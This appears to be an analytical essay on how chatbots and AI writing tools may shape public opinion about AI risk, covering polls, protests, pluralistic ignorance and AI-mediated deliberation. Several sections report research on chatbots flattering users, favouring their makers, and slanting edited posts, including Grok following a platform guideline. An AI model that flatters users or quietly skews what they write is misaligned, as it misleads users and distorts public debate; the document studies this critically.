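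A model could also favour its maker without playing down AI risk. It could excuse the company's billing problems, for example, and still describe extinction as a serious possibility. Anthropic's chief executive has called for the industry to slow down, so a model that repeated its maker's views might make users more worried. To test whether favouritism affects what models say about risk, researchers could ask all 21 models how likely a loss of control is and how well each company guards against it.

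The method compares companies, so it would also miss a bias that all their models share, such as being too favorable to every AI company. A shared bias could affect public opinion more than a bias toward one company, because people couldn't avoid it by switching to a rival's chatbot.

### Does sycophancy push people apart?

Companies train chatbots partly to give answers that users like, and users like to be agreed with, so this training encourages sycophancy. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on chatbot design, describes a study by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic chatbots endorsed users' opinions almost 50% more often than people judging the same situations did. Users also trusted the sycophantic chatbots more and preferred them.

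NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, explaining his political principles and having it compare the candidates against them. Rafael Batista, who studies how AI affects people's view of the world, told NPR that a chatbot may select facts that support the way someone already leans. The user can then leave "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". Johnson had asked ChatGPT to apply his own criteria, so an answer that fit them wasn't necessarily sycophantic, but he would have had trouble telling whether it was.

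Sycophantic chatbots could push opinions about AI risk further apart without changing the average. Suppose a translator rates the danger from AI at 70 out of 100 and a programmer rates it at 30. If a chatbot agrees with each of them and their views become five points more extreme, the gap grows from 40 points to 50. Their average is still 50, so a pollster who looked only at the average would see no change.

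The evidence that chatbots drive people apart by agreeing with them is weak. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) first established that its chatbot was measurably sycophantic, then looked at people who initially leaned in opposite directions on a decision. The two groups' decisions ended up closer together among people who talked to the chatbot than among those who didn't. One possible reason is that a chatbot can flatter someone and still mention facts they hadn't considered.

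Opinions about AI may not follow the same pattern as decisions in an experiment. But Hewitt and colleagues didn't find clear polarisation in their study of AI policy either. Chatbots often agree with their users, but researchers haven't shown that this divides the public.

### What if chatbots all lean the same way?

A bias in the model itself pushes every user in the same direction, so even a small bias can move public opinion more than much larger individual mistakes.

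Here is an invented example. Ten thousand people rate the danger from AI from 0 to 100, and each is typically 20 points away from the rating they would give if they weighed all the evidence. If the errors are independent, people who are too worried roughly cancel out people who aren't worried enough. The error in the average is only about:

20 ÷ √10,000 = 0.2 points

Now suppose that 30% of them use a chatbot that makes AI seem two points safer than the evidence warrants. This moves the average by:

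2 × 0.30 = 0.6 points

The shared push is a tenth of the size of a typical individual error and affects fewer than a third of the people, but it distorts the average three times as much as the independent errors do. With a million people, the independent errors would distort the average by only 0.02 points, while the shared push would still distort it by 0.6.

A change of 0.6 points is still too small for an ordinary poll to detect. The 30% is also a high estimate. If only 10% of people used the chatbot, which is about the share who use one for news each week, the average would move by 0.2 points. If half of the users had a different chatbot that made AI seem two points more dangerous, the two effects would cancel out.

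Different companies' models seem to lean in similar directions, so their biases may not cancel out. Hewitt and colleagues found that six models had very similar effects on people's views of AI policy. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which most of the larger models leaned slightly left politically, though the same model could lean right on one issue and left on another. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues found in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) that models from different families had broadly similar biases when they edited people's writing. They suggest this may be because the models learned from much of the same internet text. None of this research measured whether models make AI seem safer or more dangerous than the evidence warrants.

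Chatbots' bias toward the companies that make them should partly cancel out. If Grok describes xAI too favorably and Claude describes Anthropic too favorably, their users are misled about different companies.

### When AI edits what people write

AI can also influence people who never ask a chatbot anything, because they read what others have written with its help. This is AI-mediated communication, in which AI writes, rewrites, summarises or selects the messages people send one another. An early experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that writing with the help of an opinionated language model affected users' views. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that such shifts can happen without the writer noticing.

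A model's edits can change how writers come across even if no company has given the model an opinion. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 2,939 people to write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. Another 11,091 people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. The writers seemed more opinionated, competent and positive when they had used AI. Many writers objected to the changes when they learned of them, but still preferred the AI version.

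If the same thing happens with posts about AI risk, a mildly worried person could seem alarmed and a mildly hopeful one enthusiastic. Readers would then overestimate how strong other people's views are. The posts might also be more persuasive. In a further test with 8,798 readers, people trusted AI-assisted writers more, and were more persuaded by them, when the AI had distorted the writing more.

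Tsirtsis and colleagues measured whether edits also favour one side. They asked nine language models to turn short human-written texts on 13 contested topics, such as abortion, nuclear energy and gun control, into social media posts while preserving the original meaning. Software then scored the opinion in each text before and after editing, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), by comparing it with texts that people had already labelled. The bias of an edit is the change in score, so a text that moves from 0.60 to 0.65 has a bias of 0.05 in favour.

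Most combinations of model and topic showed a clear bias. Gemma, a Google model, made posts on feminism more favourable, whichever side they had started on, and posts on atheism less favourable. A model's stated opinion only roughly predicted how it would edit, with a correlation of 0.41. For example, the models spoke positively of atheism but made posts about it less favourable.

AI risk was not among the topics, but the researchers illustrate the problem with a made-up post about AI. Someone writes that AI might be a useful tool for education, and the software turns this into a call to embrace AI's potential to revolutionise education. The writer likes the livelier version and publishes it.

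### How a small bias could grow

To estimate what such edits would do to a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard mathematical model of how people influence one another. Everyone starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. In each round, person *i* forms a new opinion by averaging her original opinion with the opinions she sees others express:

*x*ᵢ(next) = *λ*ᵢ × *x*ᵢ(original) + (1 − *λ*ᵢ) × Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ × *f*(*x*ⱼ)

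Her stubbornness, *λ*ᵢ, is the weight she gives her original opinion. *W*ᵢⱼ is the share of her attention that goes to person *j*. The function *f* is the AI's edit, so she sees *f*(*x*ⱼ) rather than what *j* thinks. In the simplest version, the edit moves each opinion part of the way towards a fixed point, as if everyone had an extra neighbour whose opinion never changed.

Take an invented network in which the average opinion of AI is 50 on a 100-point scale and everyone has a stubbornness of 0.3. Each edit moves an opinion a tenth of the way towards 70, so the average post reads as 52. After one round, the average opinion is:

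0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 52 = 51.4

People now write slightly more favourable posts, and the AI edits those too. The average post reads as about 53.3, which raises the average opinion to about 52.3. The average opinion eventually settles at about 53.8, almost four points above where it started, although the edit added only two points to the original opinions.

If everyone had a stubbornness of 0.6 instead, the average would settle at about 51.3, a smaller shift than the original two points. Whether a network amplifies a bias therefore depends heavily on how stubborn people are. Earlier evidence suggests that many people don't have firm views on AI, which would make amplification more likely.

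Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on real networks, including one of about 80,000 Twitter users, and based the AI's edits on biases measured in Gemma. When 60% of users let the AI edit their posts on abortion, average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the bias of a single round of edits. That is the highest figure from a range of settings, not a typical result.

The model simulated people's opinions on real networks. It assumes that people who use the AI let it edit every post, and that readers take the edited posts at face value. It leaves out the news, offline conversations and events such as an AI accident, any of which could outweigh the effect. LinkedIn offered a tool for improving posts for more than two years and then withdrew it, so 60% adoption is far from certain. The measurements are good evidence that AI edits are biased, but the simulations show only that a network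 could amplify the bias.

Platforms can also bias a model through the instructions they give it. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the "Explain this post" feature on X, which uses Grok to add context to users' posts, on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Grok's claims supported the pro-choice posts 35% of the time and opposed them 10% of the time. Most of its claims about the pro-life posts were supportive, and only 4% opposed them. The researchers traced the difference to a guideline that told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives", and found no clear bias without it. The posts were from 2016 and covered only abortion, but a similar instruction could affect how a platform explains posts about AI risk.

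### What could reduce the bias?

Asking chatbots from more than one company is the easiest remedy. Finke and Casper recommend it to journalists and researchers, and it should help with favouritism towards a particular maker. It takes more time, though, and it won't help if all the chatbots have the same bias.

Ghosh and colleagues propose a multi-persona design, in which one chatbot would show several perspectives side by side instead of a single confident answer. Someone who asked whether AI could escape human control might see replies from the standpoints of a safety researcher, a sceptical engineer and a trade unionist. Users would have more to read, and someone would have to choose the perspectives. The design could also give a fringe view as much space as a well-supported one. The same model would usually write all the replies, so they could still share its biases. Researchers have done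 little testing of such designs with real users.

Audits, in which outsiders put the same questions to many chatbots, can catch plain errors. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on an audit of seven chatbots before the American midterms. On questions about voting, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic objected that the auditors had tested Claude partly through a connection for software developers, where some safeguards may not have been active. The auditors said a separate comparison with the ordinary website produced similar results.

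Chatbots' answers about AI risk are harder to audit than their answers about when voter registration closes, because there is no official answer to how likely a catastrophe is. Auditors could still check whether a chatbot reports experts' views accurately, gives worried and unworried users the same facts, and holds its maker to the same standard as other companies. This would take a lot of work. Finke and Casper needed more than 4,600 answers from Anthropic's models alone to measure an effect too small to notice in a single conversation, and an audit has to be repeated whenever a company releases a new model. Auditors also need to see a product's instructions to find the cause of a bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace Grok's bias to one guideline only because X had published the instructions.

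Correcting a bias can make a product less popular. Röttger and colleagues used their data to reduce the distortions that writers had objected to, but users were then less willing to accept the AI's text. A company that fixed the problem on its own could lose customers to one that didn't, which is an argument for rules that apply to every company.

Tsirtsis and colleagues think that European Union law probably doesn't cover the problem. Its rules on AI and online platforms target harms such as illegal, false or discriminatory content, and a post made slightly more enthusiastic about AI is none of these. The duty to label AI-generated text is also narrow and would rarely apply to the platforms. A stricter law would have to define what counts as a neutral edit or answer, which would be especially difficult for existential risk.

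## How do people come to see themselves as a public on AI risk?

Most Americans worry about AI, but people can share a worry without forming a public. A public is a group of people, mostly strangers, who pay attention to the same issue and know that others do too. A hospital receptionist who fears that AI will cause human extinction but never mentions it at work meets only the first condition, because she thinks almost no one else shares her fear.

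### Four accounts of a public

In *L'Opinion et la foule* (1901), the French sociologist Gabriel Tarde distinguished a public, such as the readers of a newspaper, from a crowd. A crowd gathers in one place, while the members of a public sit in separate homes and know that many others are reading the same thing at the same time. As evidence, Tarde described a reader who enjoys a newspaper until he notices that it is an old one. The stories are as interesting as before, but he now believes he is reading them alone. Tarde also thought that readers turn news into opinion by talking about it, until many private reactions settle into a few shared positions. If he is right, a large part of the reason people don't see themselves as a public on AI risk may be that, like the receptionist, they don't talk about it at work.

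In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the American philosopher John Dewey argued that when some people's dealings seriously affect others who had no part in them, those others share an interest in controlling the effects. They can act as a public only once they recognise this. Dewey feared that the effects of modern industry were so vast and indirect that the people affected could not identify themselves as a public.

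AI fits Dewey's description well, since a few companies decide what to build and everyone else lives with the results. A translator who loses her income can see that she is affected, but others think the harm will fall on somebody else. *Substance or Spectacle?*, a paper based on a Pew survey from December 2022, finds that nearly three in four workers were concerned about AI's effect on workers in general, but only about one in three were concerned for themselves. Heavy users of AI were more likely to connect the general danger to their own jobs.

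In *Imagined Communities* (1983), the political scientist Benedict Anderson asked how millions of people who will never meet can feel that they belong to one nation. Part of his answer was the daily newspaper. Each person reads it in private but knows that thousands of others are reading it that morning, and sees copies on the train and at the barber's. To see themselves as a public on AI risk, people would likewise need to follow the subject regularly and be able to picture the strangers who follow it with them, so a single frightening headline could not have this effect.

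The literary scholar Michael Warner argued in *Publics and Counterpublics* (2002) that a public exists because someone addresses it, and that strangers join it by paying attention. They don't have to live in the same place or suffer the same harm. But a single text can't create a public, because other people have to reply to it and still others have to take up those replies. An open letter about AI has only an intended audience if nobody discusses it.

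These accounts sometimes differ on who counts as a public. For Dewey, neighbours who organise because a data centre is using their water are a public, even if they never read the same news. On Warner's account, people can form a public by arguing for months under videos about an AI takeover, even if AI has never harmed any of them. People who each worry alone, however many there are, are not yet a functioning public on any of the four accounts.

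### Why can ten worried people all stay silent?

Suppose ten people in an office all worry that humans will lose control of AI. Each will say so only if she thinks at least five of the other nine agree. Nobody has raised the subject, so each guesses that only three others agree. All ten therefore stay silent, which seems to confirm their guesses. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which most people hold a view but wrongly think few others do.

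Then someone polls the office and pins the result to the noticeboard. Each of the ten people learns that the other nine agree with her, and they all say what they think.

A national poll could have the same effect, but the effect would depend on the question asked. In October 2026, 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, while 33% of Americans told Ipsos that there was a high risk of extinction. If the ten people assume that their colleagues are typical, each can estimate how many of the other nine share a view by multiplying nine by the poll's percentage.

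| What each person learns | Others she thinks agree | Does she speak? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | No |
| The office poll | 9 | Yes |
| A national poll at 62% | 9 × 0.62 = 5.6 | Yes |
| A national poll at 33% | 9 × 0.33 = 3.0 | No |

An editor's choice of which national poll to print could therefore decide whether anyone in the office says a word.

It can also matter whether people learn the result together. Suppose each of the ten is more timid and will speak only if she expects five others to speak. If the pollster tells each of them the result privately, each learns that the other nine are worried. But she thinks the others still guess three and will keep quiet, so she keeps quiet too. Posting the result on the noticeboard makes it common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The ten might still stay silent, each waiting for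 someone else to start, but they now have good reason to expect others to speak.

Some people who worry about existential risk have hoped for an AI "fire alarm", an event that makes it common knowledge that alarm about artificial general intelligence is socially acceptable instead of embarrassing. Grace (2021) examines this idea, which comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and draws on a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley. They piped smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. People on their own usually reported the smoke quickly, while groups of three tended to sit in it for much longer.

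Embarrassment is one explanation. Another is that each person saw two calm faces and decided the smoke was harmless. If the same happens with AI, other people's silence could make someone less worried as well as less willing to speak. A survey of private opinion would then underestimate how worried people would be if they talked to each other.

### Does fear of isolation keep people quiet?

In *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued that people fear isolation and constantly judge which views are gaining ground. They speak freely when they think their side is winning and fall silent when they think it is losing. The losing side then looks weaker than it is, which silences more of its supporters. In one survey question, she asked people whether they would discuss a controversial subject with a stranger sharing their compartment on a five-hour train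 journey.

Later studies have found the effect, but it is small. Carroll Glynn, Andrew Hayes and James Shanahan pooled 17 studies in 1997 and found a correlation of about 0.05 between thinking that others agree and being willing to speak. Jörg Matthes, Johannes Knoll and Christian von Sikorski pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants in 2018 and found a correlation of 0.10, which means perceived support accounted for about 1% of the differences in people's willingness to speak. The effect was stronger when people were talking to family, friends or neighbours, whose opinion of them presumably matters more than a stranger's.

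The effect may be larger than average on subjects where speaking out could make someone look foolish, and extinction from AI may be one of them. In November 2026, a man joined a march in London to warn about it alongside hundreds of people who agreed with him, but he still told a reporter, "I know it sounds very crazy and very science fiction", according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

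Researchers have also reproduced the pattern among AI agents. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes simulated groups in which 80% of the agents privately opposed a policy but conformed in discussion. Afterwards, GPT-4o-mini agents estimated that 66% of the group opposed it, and GPT-4o agents estimated 49%. The agents had inferred agreement from polite silence, as the theory predicts. But language models learn from human writing, which includes a lot about conformity, so the simulation is poor evidence of how much real people misjudge each other's views in this way.

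### Do people misjudge what others think about AI?

There don't seem to be any good surveys of what people think others believe about AI risk. Studies of related beliefs suggest that worried people may not feel as alone as the office example implies.

*Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) reports a survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with about 250 people each. Participants consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI, and this made them less willing to adopt it themselves. If this holds more widely, people who like AI are the ones who feel outnumbered. But someone could easily think that her colleagues dislike AI and that none of them fears it will cause human extinction.

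People may also judge others by what they can see. KQED describes research on students, who may overestimate how many of their classmates use AI because they hear people talk about ChatGPT and see it open on laptops. Worry about AI is harder to see than use. In *I see a double-edged sword*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied another belief about other people. They asked 1,004 Americans how ChatGPT affects others compared with themselves, and related the gap to views on regulation.

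The nearest good evidence is about climate change, so it is only an analogy. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. They found that 89% wanted their government to do more to fight global warming. About 69% said they would give 1% of their income every month to help, but on average people guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) surveyed 6,119 Americans and found that 80% to 90% of them underestimated how many Americans were concerned about climate change and supported major policies to limit it.

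Some of this may come from the way people guess percentages. Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* describes a 2026 study by Kevin Tiede, Katharina Maur and Cornelia Betsch in which people underestimated large shares and overestimated small ones. People who aren't sure of a percentage tend to guess near the middle. That can't fully explain the result from Andre and colleagues, because a guess pulled from 69% towards 50% should not end up at 43%. People may also have been cynical about their neighbours' generosity in particular. That cynicism may have been partly justified, since people can say they would give up 1% of their income without having to do it.

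Because people guess towards the middle, publishing polls about AI could make majority views look more common than people thought and minority views less common. If guesses fall halfway between the true figure and 50%, the 91% of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI guardrails were important would look to others like about 70%, and publishing the poll would encourage them. But the 33% who see a high risk of extinction would look like about 41%, so they would learn from the poll that they have fewer allies than they thought.

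Correcting a false impression may also do less than campaigners hope. In the study by Tiede and colleagues, telling people the true figures did not make them more willing to donate to climate protection, according to the University of Erfurt. Tiede suggests that practical obstacles matter more. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* tested a similar correction on 3,653 adults in 11 countries. Powdthavee (2025), who worked on the study, describes it as largely ineffective, except that it slightly increased people's willingness to express their opinion.

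That exception matters here because the ten people in the office needed only to speak. A published poll could therefore start conversations about AI risk without leading to donations, petitions or votes. But the increase was small, and the people in the example kept quiet only because they had guessed wrong. Real people also keep quiet because the subject bores them or they would rather talk about something else.

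### What do polls and open letters make visible?

Polls are the most obvious way for people worried about AI risk to learn that others share their concern. Readers have reason to ask who paid for a poll, because the sponsor chooses the questions and decides whether to publish the results.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, published a poll about expert-level AI. Just under one in ten Americans wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. A majority wanted it developed either never or only after it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. According to an opinion piece in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal review process for AI.

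University surveys found similar views, so it is unlikely that the campaigners invented the mood. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little about AI. In another survey, which its researchers reported in the Cobb County Courier article *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said AI would threaten the future of humanity, and 58% of Americans wanted strict government regulation.

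Open letters name particular people who are willing to express their fear of AI publicly. A reader who learns from a poll that 62% of voters share her fear still doesn't know who they are. The researchers and executives who signed the 2023 extinction statement made the subject somewhat less embarrassing, although AI Impacts found that experts' worry is a weak argument on its own.

A letter can also show how risky it is to speak. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies to let staff raise concerns without retaliation. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Their colleagues learned that at least four current employees were worried, but not which ones they could talk to.

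In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute invited anyone to sign a statement against building superintelligence, and more than 100,000 people did. In Warner's terms, the signers were strangers taking up an address. But signing takes under a minute, and many may never have thought about the subject again.

Critics argue that donors have manufactured this public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports on influencers who warn about AI's dangers and on their funding. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for people's negative feelings about AI. Donors can pay for more messages, but this is a weak explanation for the general mood. People worry more about jobs and privacy than about extinction, and worry about AI in general rose sharply in 2023, as people were trying ChatGPT for themselves. Tobacco and oil companies have also paid to influence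 opinion, but that doesn't mean their audiences had no real views.

### Who turns up to protests?

Joining a protest takes more commitment than giving a signature, and protesters can see one another. Pause AI UK, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful models, held its first protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, and two people came. Foot (2026) reports in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that tens of thousands signed up to the campaign in September 2026, after the news that AI agents had hacked companies and the warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic. The group's director, Joseph Miller, said, "Suddenly the message clicks."

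Two months later, hundreds marched to Downing Street carrying placards with messages such as "AI is an extinction threat" (News, *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns*, 2026). That is far more than two people, but a small fraction of the new supporters. If 20,000 had signed up and 500 marched, one in 40 would have come. A February march past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta had already drawn more than 300, so the surge in sign-ups does not seem to have produced a comparable rise in turnout.

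Organisers of a proposed march in Washington have tried to solve the problem of the ten silent people. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks people to pledge to march only if 100,000 others do, so nobody has to risk standing in a small crowd. The page says marches can be very powerful if they are large but "can send the wrong message if they're small".

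By the end of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1% of the target. In August, MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, still described the march as conditional. The page shows every visitor the running total, so it also makes the shortfall common knowledge. In the discussion of *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March*, one person who had pledged suspected that the wording put people off, because many might want companies to stop building superintelligence without accepting the page's claim that it would kill everyone.

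Others hope that common knowledge could restrain AI developers without marches or laws. *Coordination by common knowledge*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people also coordinate without rules. If everyone knew that an uncontrollable AI would be disastrous, and knew that everyone else knew it, perhaps nobody would build one. This works best when people already want the same outcome and only doubt one another. A developer who thinks the danger is exaggerated, or that his own system is safe, would have no reason to stop.

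### What did the midterms reveal?

Far more people have acted on data centres than on extinction. An election publishes a count of secret votes, so it can show voters how many others agree with them. In November 2026, Americans approved 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures that restricted data centres, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. Cato, a libertarian think tank, generally opposes such restrictions, but these details are a fair reason for caution. Places that vote on data centres are also likely to be places where people already object to them.

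PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres. More than half of voters in CBS News' exit poll called data centres a major factor in their vote, though other issues mattered more to them.

The defeat of politicians who favoured AI is weaker evidence. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "AI boosters". But Republicans did badly everywhere that year. If 80% of Republicans in close seats were boosters, about 12 of the 15 losers would be boosters even if no voter cared about AI. To show that favouring AI hurt candidates, Newsweek would have to compare boosters with sceptics from the same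 party in similar districts.

### One public or several?

In an August 2026 survey described in Talking Points Memo, academic researchers asked 1,000 Americans to explain their opposition to data centres in their own words. Quinnipiac had instead offered a fixed list of reasons that left out AI itself. Some 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the AI industry. Dewey would recognise most of these people as a public, because they know who is affecting them and have organised to stop them, but they are mainly concerned with water, noise and electricity.

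British campaigners have split along similar lines. PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together in February 2026, and the organisers invited people already affected by AI to speak alongside experts on its risks. Pull the Plug then called its own march for December. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and damage to the environment, but does not mention extinction. In it, the group also invites climate, anti-racist, trade union and student groups to march as blocs.

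Before the February march, *You should come to the AI protest* told readers that some marchers would care about data centres and others about child safety. It asked readers to accept this, arguing that the demand was a conditional pause and that coalitions were a necessary part of change. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, one marcher expressed mixed feelings about the other participants. This marcher expects superintelligence to kill everyone but is otherwise "pretty bullish on AI progress", and considers worries about AI's water use "dumb", though others at the march might have come because of them.

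Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a stronger version of that argument. It argues that protests about future superintelligence can rally only so many people with hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does. Responding to a Molotov cocktail attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the article suggests that such violence may be a foreseeable result of warning people about AI before building a broad movement that could turn their anxiety and anger into politics.

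Travis M. finds in *Study Report*, the longer account of the Clearer Thinking survey, that Americans who worry about one AI risk tend to worry about the others too. A single underlying factor explained about half of the variation in answers about 16 concerns. Similarly, CBS News found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good were more likely to oppose a local data centre. The pattern in the Clearer Thinking survey may be partly due to some people giving high ratings to everything on a list. People who distrust AI in general also don't necessarily see themselves as being on the same side.

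The evidence fits several overlapping publics better than a single one. A small public is organised around the risk of extinction and is well aware of itself as a public. A much larger one has formed around data centres and has won votes. Artists, parents and workers have their own causes, and Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* adds housing campaigners and schoolchildren. These publics could still unite behind a demand such as independent testing or a legal right to object. Dewey thought modern life normally has too many publics, because each new technology affects different people in different ways.

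### Do private chats hide concern from other people?

Someone who asks a friend whether AI could end the human race gets an opinion and also reveals that the question is on her mind. If she asks a chatbot, no other person learns that she is worried. Gabriel Tarde thought that conversation turned news into opinion, but a conversation with a chatbot involves only one person. If ten coworkers all took their fears to a chatbot, each could become well informed about AI risk and still underestimate how many of the others were worried.

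Researchers have not tested whether this happens. It depends on whether chatting with AI replaces talk with other people or adds to it. The receptionist had already decided not to raise extinction at work, so her chatbot conversations don't replace any that her colleagues would have heard. The chatbot might even help her speak up by giving her a clear version of the argument and the confidence to use it. A diary study could partly answer the question by asking people each evening whether they had discussed AI that day, and whether it was with a person or a chatbot.

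AI companies could count how many users privately ask chatbots about job loss or extinction each month and publish the totals, much as search engines publish search trends. Worried users would then see that others were asking the same questions. But outsiders would find the figures hard to check, and the companies have an interest in how worried the public appears.

### Can AI help groups find shared statements?

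AI can also help people learn what they agree on. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) built one such system, the "Habermas Machine", named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how free discussion can make decisions legitimate. They tested it on several thousand people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five discussing political questions.

Each member of a group writes down an opinion. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system picks the draft with the broadest predicted support. Members criticise it in writing, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised version.

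Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's about 56% of the time. That is a fairly narrow margin, and the mediators were other participants, not professionals. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) notes that the system's statements also included dissenting views, not just those of the majority.

People can accept a shared statement for different reasons. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines common ground as what participants accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. A statement could also include both where a group agrees and where it disagrees, which might suit the overlapping publics around AI. Someone who fears extinction and someone who resents her electricity bill could both accept that companies should have to publish their plans before building a data centre, and the statement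 could include their disagreement about almost everything else.

Critics doubt that agreement is the right target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's argument that building a machine to maximise consensus misreads Habermas, who treated a degree of consensus as a precondition for good discussion and did not want discussion steered towards it. Palomo Hernández points out that designers make political choices when they decide what the system optimises and how it combines opinions. On AI risk, a search for wide agreement could favour mild statements such as "AI should be safe", which would offend nobody but would not show whether the group wanted a pause in AI development.

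The Habermas Machine was built by an AI company, Google DeepMind, which is a particular problem when the subject is AI. Finke and Casper found no favouritism towards Google in its models' answers about news stories, but they didn't test mediation. To check a mediator for bias, researchers could give the same set of opinions about AI risk to models from several companies and to human mediators, then ask participants which mediators' statements weakened their criticisms.

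The number of people who can take part is also limited. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Other systems, such as Pol.is, require less effort. Pol.is users vote on short statements written by others, and the software groups users who voted similarly, so they can see which statements win support across the groups. *Habermolt* proposes reducing the effort further by having each person delegate the discussion to an AI representative.

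Delegating deliberation to AI representatives would save people a lot of time, but it could remove the shared awareness that makes them a public. Members of a Habermas Machine group see a statement that responds to what they wrote, and they know the others are reading it too. If ten AI representatives agreed that loss of control was a serious danger, the ten people they represented would still have to read the result, and know that the others had read it, before any of them brought it up in conversation.

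## How does this differ from earlier publics formed by newspapers and broadcasting?

Newspapers and television gave people this shared awareness as a by-product. An American who watched the evening news in 1983 knew that millions of strangers were watching it too. Tarde and Anderson described a similar awareness among newspaper readers. Someone who asks a chatbot about AI risk gets an answer that nobody else sees. This is one of six ways the main media differ.

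| | Newspapers | Broadcasting | Social platforms | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do people receive the same content? | Yes, if they read the same paper | Yes, if they watch the same channel | Partly, since feeds differ but popular posts reach millions | No, since each answer depends on the question |
| At the same time? | The same day | The same moment | Often within a few days | No |
| Can they see the rest of the audience? | Indirectly, such as from copies on a train | Indirectly, such as from ratings and talk at work | Yes, but mostly the people who post | No |
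| Can they answer back? | By letter, though editors print few | By letter or telephone | Yes, in public | Yes, in private |
| Who selects the content? | Editors | Editors and programme makers | Users, then ranking software | The user's question, the model's training and the company's instructions |
| Does the medium have a stake in AI? | Some | Sometimes, through its owner | Often a large one | Yes, because it is an AI product |

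These typical cases have exceptions. A radio phone-in lets a few listeners answer back, and a chatbot user can post a screenshot of the answer she received for thousands of people to see.

Chatbots partly depart from the trend that social platforms began. Platforms mostly pass on what users write, but an AI company's model writes every chatbot answer. One organisation therefore shapes what a huge audience hears, as a television network does, although each person hears something different, alone, in reply to their own question.

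Each of the four media has some stake in AI. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 over the use of its articles, while other publishers sell their articles to AI companies. Google owns YouTube and makes Gemini, and X belongs to the company that makes Grok. People who switch from ChatGPT to YouTube because they distrust AI companies therefore still rely on an AI company.

### Was there a better public before?

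Jürgen Habermas's *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962) gives the best-known theory of how media change a public. The public sphere is the part of social life in which private people meet to discuss matters of common concern and hold the state to account. Habermas thought it emerged in the coffee houses of eighteenth-century England and the salons of France. In principle, people there judged an argument by its merits rather than by the speaker's rank, and they could discuss any subject.

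Habermas argued that commerce helped create a public that debated politics and later ruined it. In his account, mass newspapers and broadcasting turned that public into an audience that consumed politics, and companies and parties learned to win approval through publicity instead of argument. The age of three television channels, which people may now look back on fondly, was part of the decline he described in 1962.

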